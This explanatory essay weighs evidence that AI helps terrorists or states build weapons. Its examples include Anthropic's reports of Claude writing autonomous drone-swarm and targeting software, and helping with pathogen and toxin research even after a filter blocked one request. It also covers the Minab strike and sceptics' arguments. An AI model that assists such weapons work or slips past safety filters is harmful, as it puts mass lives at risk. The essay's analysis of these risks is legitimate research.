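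The Houthis are a non-state militia, but they govern millions of people and receive weapons from a state. Their experience is therefore little evidence of what a few people could do on their own.

### Drones, targeting software and hacking

Anthropic found five other weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia. In one of the Russian cases, an apparently freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The drones were supposed to choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. It claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

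In a Chinese case, a user with apparent links to military research built software that ranked an enemy's radars, missile sites and command posts in the order they should be suppressed. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The remaining cases involved a defence against torpedoes, the purchase of restricted goods for Russian customers and research into foreign microwave weapons.

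The people in these cases were working for armed forces or hoping to sell to them. Armies can hire programmers, so AI mainly saved them time and wages. AI could matter more for the freelance team, whose project would normally take a larger staff.

The hacking cases Anthropic reports involve a greater change in what individuals can do. The company describes lone operators who attacked many victims at once, which it says would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the pattern as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". The criminals mostly stole data and demanded money for it. Those who attacked one energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. That could be physically dangerous, but a criminal who wants a ransom has little reason to hurt anyone.

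None of this activity used Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable classes. The company found one misuse of those models in the period, by a developer trying to copy their abilities.

### Scientists with state links

The users in the five biology cases in Anthropic's report were working scientists, not terrorists, and several of them were doing research with state support. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries partly to protect them.

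In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a virus and select the versions that caused the most disease in animals. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic later found that the research had continued and that Claude had helped edit some of its results.

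In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird virus adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that these models had given limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and some help designing studies.

A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for a laboratory associated with a state in about an hour. The proposed research aimed to identify viral genes that disable the body's defences and confirm that removing one makes the virus milder. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the genes' effect.

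The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. In one, a researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, for the stated purpose of finding painkillers and other drugs. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through because the company had designed them to keep known weapons away from novices, not to judge whether a new molecule was meant as a medicine.

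These cases are ambiguous, and people who have seen the evidence describe them differently. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether the first project was meant for a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. This goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. The company writes that it does not consider the cases evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

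Innocent explanations are plausible for all five. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists may hide their location only because Anthropic does not serve their country. But a scientist's good intentions do not prove that the work is harmless. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

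It is also unclear how much Claude's help sped up the projects. If Claude saves a scientist two weeks of writing on a two-year project, the project finishes about 2% sooner, but advice that prevents a failed experiment could save months. Anthropic says that Claude's help ranged from managing documents to real research assistance, but it does not estimate how much time any of the projects saved.

Unlike the uplift trials, the cases provide evidence about trained biologists with access to laboratories. These biologists went to some trouble to use Claude and kept coming back, so they presumably found it useful. But Anthropic does not link any of them to a weapon or an attack, so the cases fall far short of showing lethal uplift.

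Weber's alarm led him to ask that only trusted researchers have access to AI that can do biology at this level. He also told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are developing banned biological weapons. A supporter of the backfire argument would expect someone so worried about rival states to ask for faster American development rather than limits on access.

### The strike on the school in Minab

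The no-demonstration argument concerns non-state actors, so an army's actions cannot refute it. But people often shorten it to the claim that AI has not killed people on a large scale. That broader claim became much harder to defend after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

In the Iran war, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

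Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for what went wrong. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to The Next Web, Maven reportedly used Claude, and Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

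These accounts could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still present a school as a target if its data is out of date. The officers using it can then trust the result too much or approve it too quickly. Palantir would then be right that its product had not malfunctioned, and the officials would be right that reliance on AI had contributed to the deaths.

If AI mattered here, it was most plausibly because of its speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace does not show how long anybody spent checking this one. Fifty teams sharing the work equally would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began. Still, a system that produces targets faster than people can check them makes it more likely that a mistake will get through.

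Old information has also led to such mistakes without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps. The number of deaths in Minab due to AI is zero if officers would have ordered the strike on the same old intelligence anyway, and about 120 if a slower process would have caught the error. Only a detailed account of how officers chose and checked the target could show which is true.

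Minab is therefore a possible case of AI contributing to more than a hundred deaths in one attack, so the evidence does not support the claim that AI has never been lethal on that scale. The attack is not a case of AI helping terrorists. Maven depends on military intelligence and is useful only to someone with the aircraft and missiles to strike what it finds. A terrorist group with the same language model would not have that intelligence or those weapons.

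The harm was also different in kind, because no published account suggests that American officers meant to kill schoolchildren. If AI contributed to the strike, it did so by helping them make a terrible mistake.

The strike weakens one assumption behind a race to beat terrorists, that AI is safe once the right government has it. A government that rushes AI into its armed forces immediately risks errors like this one, while the terrorist attack it hopes to prevent may never happen.

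### The cases compared

Showing that someone used AI is usually much easier than showing that the AI changed the outcome, so the last column of this table covers both.

| Actor | AI's role | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas bomber, 2025 | Answered questions during preparation | Attacker dead, seven people injured | Strong for use, weak for any effect |
| Palm Springs bomber, 2025 | Research on explosions | Attacker dead, four people injured | Fairly strong for use, weak for any effect |
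| Red Fort group, 2025 | Alleged research on explosives and rockets | Attacker and 11 others dead, 29 people injured | Moderate for use, weak for any effect |
| Boko Haram, about 2023–2025 | Weapons support, tactics and reviews of attacks | Members report stronger bombs and better tactics; deaths due to AI unknown | Fairly strong for use, moderate for some effect |
| Yemen cell, 2026 | Guidance software for missiles | Test firing appears to have failed | Strong for use, moderate for faster development |
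| Scientists with state links, 2026 | Grant applications, data analysis and research design | No known weapon or attack | Strong for use, weak for any link to weapons |
| American forces in Iran, 2026 | Help with selecting targets | About 120 children dead in Minab | Strong for use in the war, disputed for this strike |

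## What the lack of a mass-casualty case does and does not show

No one has yet shown that AI helped terrorists kill a hundred people in a single attack. Sceptics add that terrorists had little success with unconventional weapons before AI either, even when they had money, scientists and years to work. Governments have to decide how much this record should reassure them.

### Terrorists' record before AI

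Sceptics most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world and hoped to bring it about. Aum had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited some of Japan's most talented young people. No other non-state group has run a larger biological weapons programme, but Aum's failed repeatedly. The cult did make a nerve agent, which its members released in the crowded Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing thirteen people.

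Later groups did no better. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the network behind them, recalled that the blasts killed people but the chemical did not. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It used similar bombs dozens of times and later made a chemical agent used in the First World War, though at lower concentrations than armies used then.

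Simpler weapons killed more people. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters. A man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 killed 14, one more than died in Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. Making a difficult weapon somewhat easier with AI would change this pattern only if the weapon also appealed to people who can already get a gun or a truck, or to people who want far more deaths than either can cause.

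### The sceptics' case about AI

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made an early, careful version of the case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed the published evidence on two ways AI might make a biological attack more likely: a language model could give people information and help them plan, or a specialised biological tool could help them design something harmful.

For language models, the most alarming result came from a 2023 study in which students with no scientific training used chatbots. The study concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it did not compare the students with anyone who had only the internet. Other researchers made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

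Biological tools also had clear limits. The protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, were less useful for designing drugs than shapes measured by experiment. Such programs learn patterns from data and contain almost no physics or chemistry, so researchers found it hard to apply the predictions outside simulations.

Peppin and colleagues also considered all the steps from intending harm to releasing a weapon, of which getting information is usually an early one. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk and called for studies of the whole process. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI and benefit from such a conclusion, but others came from universities and a research institute, and readers can check their argument against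 the studies they cite.

Arnold and Mauroni, in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), object that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become "so fantastical" that nightmare scenarios are taking over policy. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), criticise terrorism researchers who assume that extremists of every kind adopt new technology quickly and skilfully.

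Sceptics can also argue that biological attacks are limited more by a lack of people who want to carry them out than by a lack of skill. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If lack of skill had been the main barrier, attacks should have become more common as the number of biologists grew.

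The usual explanation for the lack of a mass-casualty case is that hardly anyone has both the skills and the wish to cause one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out this argument, which comes from the writer Holden Karnofsky. AI could give the skills to people who already have the wish. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could, and that biologists are no different from anyone else. Among 30,000 capable people, there is a 97% chance that nobody has the wish. If AI increased the number of capable people to three million, about three of them would have it.

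Both sides can therefore explain why biologists so rarely attack anyone. They disagree about whether AI will increase the number of people capable of an attack from tens of thousands to millions, and the rarity of attacks by today's biologists is not evidence either way.

### Whether another group would fail as Aum did

Police and security specialists had often told Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich that Aum's failure showed that people exaggerated the risk of bioterrorism. In *War on the Rocks* on November 20, 2026, Marshall and Juelich replied that Aum lacked much of the expertise that people credit it with. Ovchinsky (2026) retells their article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism").

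Seiichi Endo, the head of Aum's biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and started graduate work in virology without finishing it. But the cult worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins, which he knew less about. A weapons programme also needs engineers, and Endo gave key tasks to members with no training in biology. When the group learned that a commercial sprayer would take two months to arrive, Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, told members to build one, and it kept breaking down.

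Aum's organisation added to its difficulties. Secrecy kept members from consulting the people who knew most, and those who made technical decisions often did not understand them. Rivals within the cult also rushed projects into use without testing them properly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes Aum's struggles as much to its "often bungling approach" as to the difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

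Al-Qaeda had similar trouble. Its leaders hoped a specialist would give them a quick and cheap programme. The microbiologist they found complained that he had too few staff and too little time, and was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

Marshall and Juelich think AI could fill some of these gaps. A group could consult a model on many subjects without recruiting an expert in each or letting more people in on the secret. They cite Boko Haram's special AI units as evidence that extremists can organise to use this kind of help.

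Marshall and Juelich's argument is stronger on knowledge than on organisation. Aum's leader, who would not wait two months for a working sprayer, might well have ignored a chatbot that advised him to wait. Boko Haram's units worked on conventional weapons, which its fighters already knew how to use. Marshall and Juelich give good reasons not to treat Aum's failure as proof that every group will fail, but they do not show that the next one would succeed.

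They also report that general-purpose models can now operate AI tools built for biology. This weakens one of Peppin and colleagues' recommendations, which was to pay more attention to those tools than to general-purpose models. In one experiment, Claude received five instructions in ordinary language and used 12 design tools to propose molecules that would bind to scorpion toxins, as an antivenom would. Laboratory tests confirmed that 17 of the molecules did.

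Some biologists doubt that inexperience in the laboratory will stop many people. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues from SecureBio argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes their opinion worth having, but people who have practised a skill for years can forget how hard it was to learn. In Hong and colleagues' trial, few novices completed the core tasks, although many learned from the internet alone how to keep cells alive. Inexperience therefore seems to be a real obstacle, but a poor one to rely on against somebody with more than eight weeks to practise.

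### What three quiet years are worth

Years without a catastrophe matter only if the warnings imply that one should have happened by now. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

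The question was about the risk in 2028, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. "Human-caused" is also broader than "terrorist", and could cover a state's weapon or a laboratory accident. But the two figures help us work out how much a period without a mass-casualty case can show.

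Suppose that one of these figures had already applied since the Bletchley summit in November 2023, about three years ago. If the chance of an epidemic is *p* each year, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³:

0.997³ ≈ 99.1% if the yearly risk is 0.3%

0.985³ ≈ 95.6% if the yearly risk is 1.5%

Three years without an epidemic of this kind are therefore only about 1.04 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 50.9% chance. It would take about 57 such years to make the lower figure twice as likely as the higher one, and about 190 to make it ten times as likely. A single epidemic would make the higher figure five times as likely as the lower one.

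Quiet years count for much more against people who expected a catastrophe soon.

| Yearly risk | Chance of three quiet years | How much the quiet years favour a risk of 0.3% instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 95.6% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 72.9% | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 34.3% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 12.5% | 7.9 times |

The sceptics are right that anyone who predicted in 2023 that AI would probably cause such an epidemic within a year or two should now be less confident. But most of the serious warnings are about a small risk of a very large disaster, and three years without one is little evidence against them.

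Even three years overstates the relevant period, because the models of 2023 were much less capable than those of 2026. Weapons projects also take time, so a group that began work with a model from mid-2025 might still be working in December 2026.

The record is stronger evidence about smaller attacks, because they should happen more often. If AI-assisted terrorists had a 20% chance each year of killing at least a hundred people in one attack, the chance of three years without such an attack would be only 51%. But this calculation assumes that somebody would notice AI's role. Investigators can seldom recover an attacker's conversations with a chatbot from a war zone, and nobody has established how many deaths Boko Haram's use of AI has caused. The origin of even a vast epidemic can remain in doubt, as the dispute over whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident shows.

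Past attacks are also a poor guide to an attack of a new kind. *Dark Speculation* calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Subrahmanian and his co-author Daniel Byman point out that the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a new way. The same example gives sceptics some support, since the hijackers succeeded without any advanced weapon.

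Arnold and Mauroni warn against treating the possible as plausible. The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite mistake in 1962, writing about Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A short period without a mass-casualty case cannot show which mistake a government is making.

### Small trials, old models and safeguards

Sceptics also rely on trials that found little or no uplift, but the largest laboratory trial could not rule out a substantial gain. Trials of this size are particularly bad at detecting changes in rare outcomes. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing an entire weapons project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a trial with 77 people in each group, there would be a 92% chance that nobody in either group succeeded, in which case the researchers would miss the tenfold gain. If 10,000 people tried the same project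 outside the trial, about ten would succeed instead of one.

The models also change faster than researchers can test them. Peppin and colleagues relied mainly on trials of GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models released by early 2024. Even the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. The results are still useful, because some of the obstacles that novices met, such as unsteady hands or a failure to notice a mistake, remain when models improve. But the results can't show that a terrorist would gain little from the models of late 2026.

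Safeguards could also partly explain the absence of mass-casualty attacks. If a company's filter stops somebody from getting help with a weapon, there is no attack to report, and the outcome looks the same as if there had been no threat. But people can explain any period without attacks this way, so anyone who does should be able to point to evidence of attempts that safeguards stopped.

There is little published evidence of terrorists seeking AI help with mass-casualty weapons. The biology cases Anthropic reported involved working scientists, and the company did not link any of them to a terrorist group. AI models' safeguards were also incomplete. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the results of questioning 27 models about weapons of mass destruction, and 15 of them gave information beyond what was publicly available.

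Open-weight models provide a partial test, because users can remove their safeguards. If safeguards have been the main obstacle for attackers, serious attempts should become more common as open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. If attackers mostly lack practical skill, or prefer guns, the number of attempts should change much less.

### Evidence that could settle more

Sceptics can fairly object that if three quiet years hardly count against a risk of 1.5%, and even 50 would count for little, people could defend almost any small probability in the same way. Anyone who believes the figure needs a different kind of evidence for it.

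Expert opinion is evidence, but not very strong evidence. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in the largest laboratory trial much more than it did. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology, but the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% come from the median expert.

Forecasters do respond to evidence, though. After Parry and colleagues showed them the trial's results, most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates moved closer together after they also saw each other's forecasts. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk would be twice as high. The risk would rise less than the uplift because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs.

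Tracking failed weapons projects could reveal more about the risk than counting years without an epidemic, since there should be many more failures than successes. Suppose one in 50 serious attempts causes a large epidemic. A 1.5% yearly risk of such an epidemic then implies an average of 0.75 serious attempts a year, and a 0.3% risk implies 0.15. Three years without a serious attempt would be about six times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, while three years without an epidemic would be only 1.04 times as likely.

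Counting attempts works only if police find most of them, and it would miss the danger if AI made each attempt more likely to succeed without encouraging more people to try. Investigators should therefore look at how far a group got and who was in it. If a few amateurs got further than Aum had, and their chat records showed a model solving problems that none of them could, that would be strong evidence of uplift even if nobody died. If groups with good models kept getting stuck where Aum did, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

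The Belfer Center's October 2026 study of a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. It also covers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute. Juelich co-wrote the study with others including Stephen Casper, who had co-written the sceptical review with Peppin two years earlier. The two positions are compatible, because Peppin and colleagues wrote about the models of their time and asked for better ways to assess later ones.

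Casper and his co-authors published their predictions in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to decide after an attack that they had expected it to happen that way. If an attack happened in a way the predictions didn't describe, the authors would have been right to worry but wrong about which mistakes to prevent. Another year without an attack would test the predictions much less, because they concern how an attack would happen, not how soon. It would also be useful to predict what investigators should find first, such as a failed plot in which AI did work that nobody in the group could do.

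### Acting without proof

AI developers have not waited for such evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes them as automated filters that monitor users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. The company called this a precaution because it had no proof that the model could help someone build a weapon but could no longer confidently rule it out. Its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

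Anthropic in effect reversed the burden of proof that sceptics apply. It asked whether it could show that the model did not make people more able to kill, rather than whether anybody had shown that it did. This standard is very hard to meet, because no trial of a practical size can rule out a small change in the likelihood of a rare event. A developer that applies it strictly will end up adding safeguards to every capable model.

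In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help people with limited training make a known weapon, and said it could no longer give the assurance it had given for older models. This is a stronger statement than the one from 2025, but it is still a judgement about what the model could do, not a report of an attack.

Whether precautions like these are reasonable depends on what they cost. If the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a larger increase in deaths from attackers who work alone. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of people with a science degree who could make a fairly complex virus, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly risk of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15%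 to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which the study values at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates.

If that estimate were ten times too high, a filter that prevented a tenth of the harm would still be worth about $1 billion a year. The filter's main drawback would be blocking some legitimate scientists' questions, but its drawbacks would have to be large to outweigh that benefit. A long halt to AI development could cost far more than $100 billion a year, so the same estimates alone would not justify one. They also don't support building AI faster, because the extra risk comes from capabilities that faster development would bring sooner.
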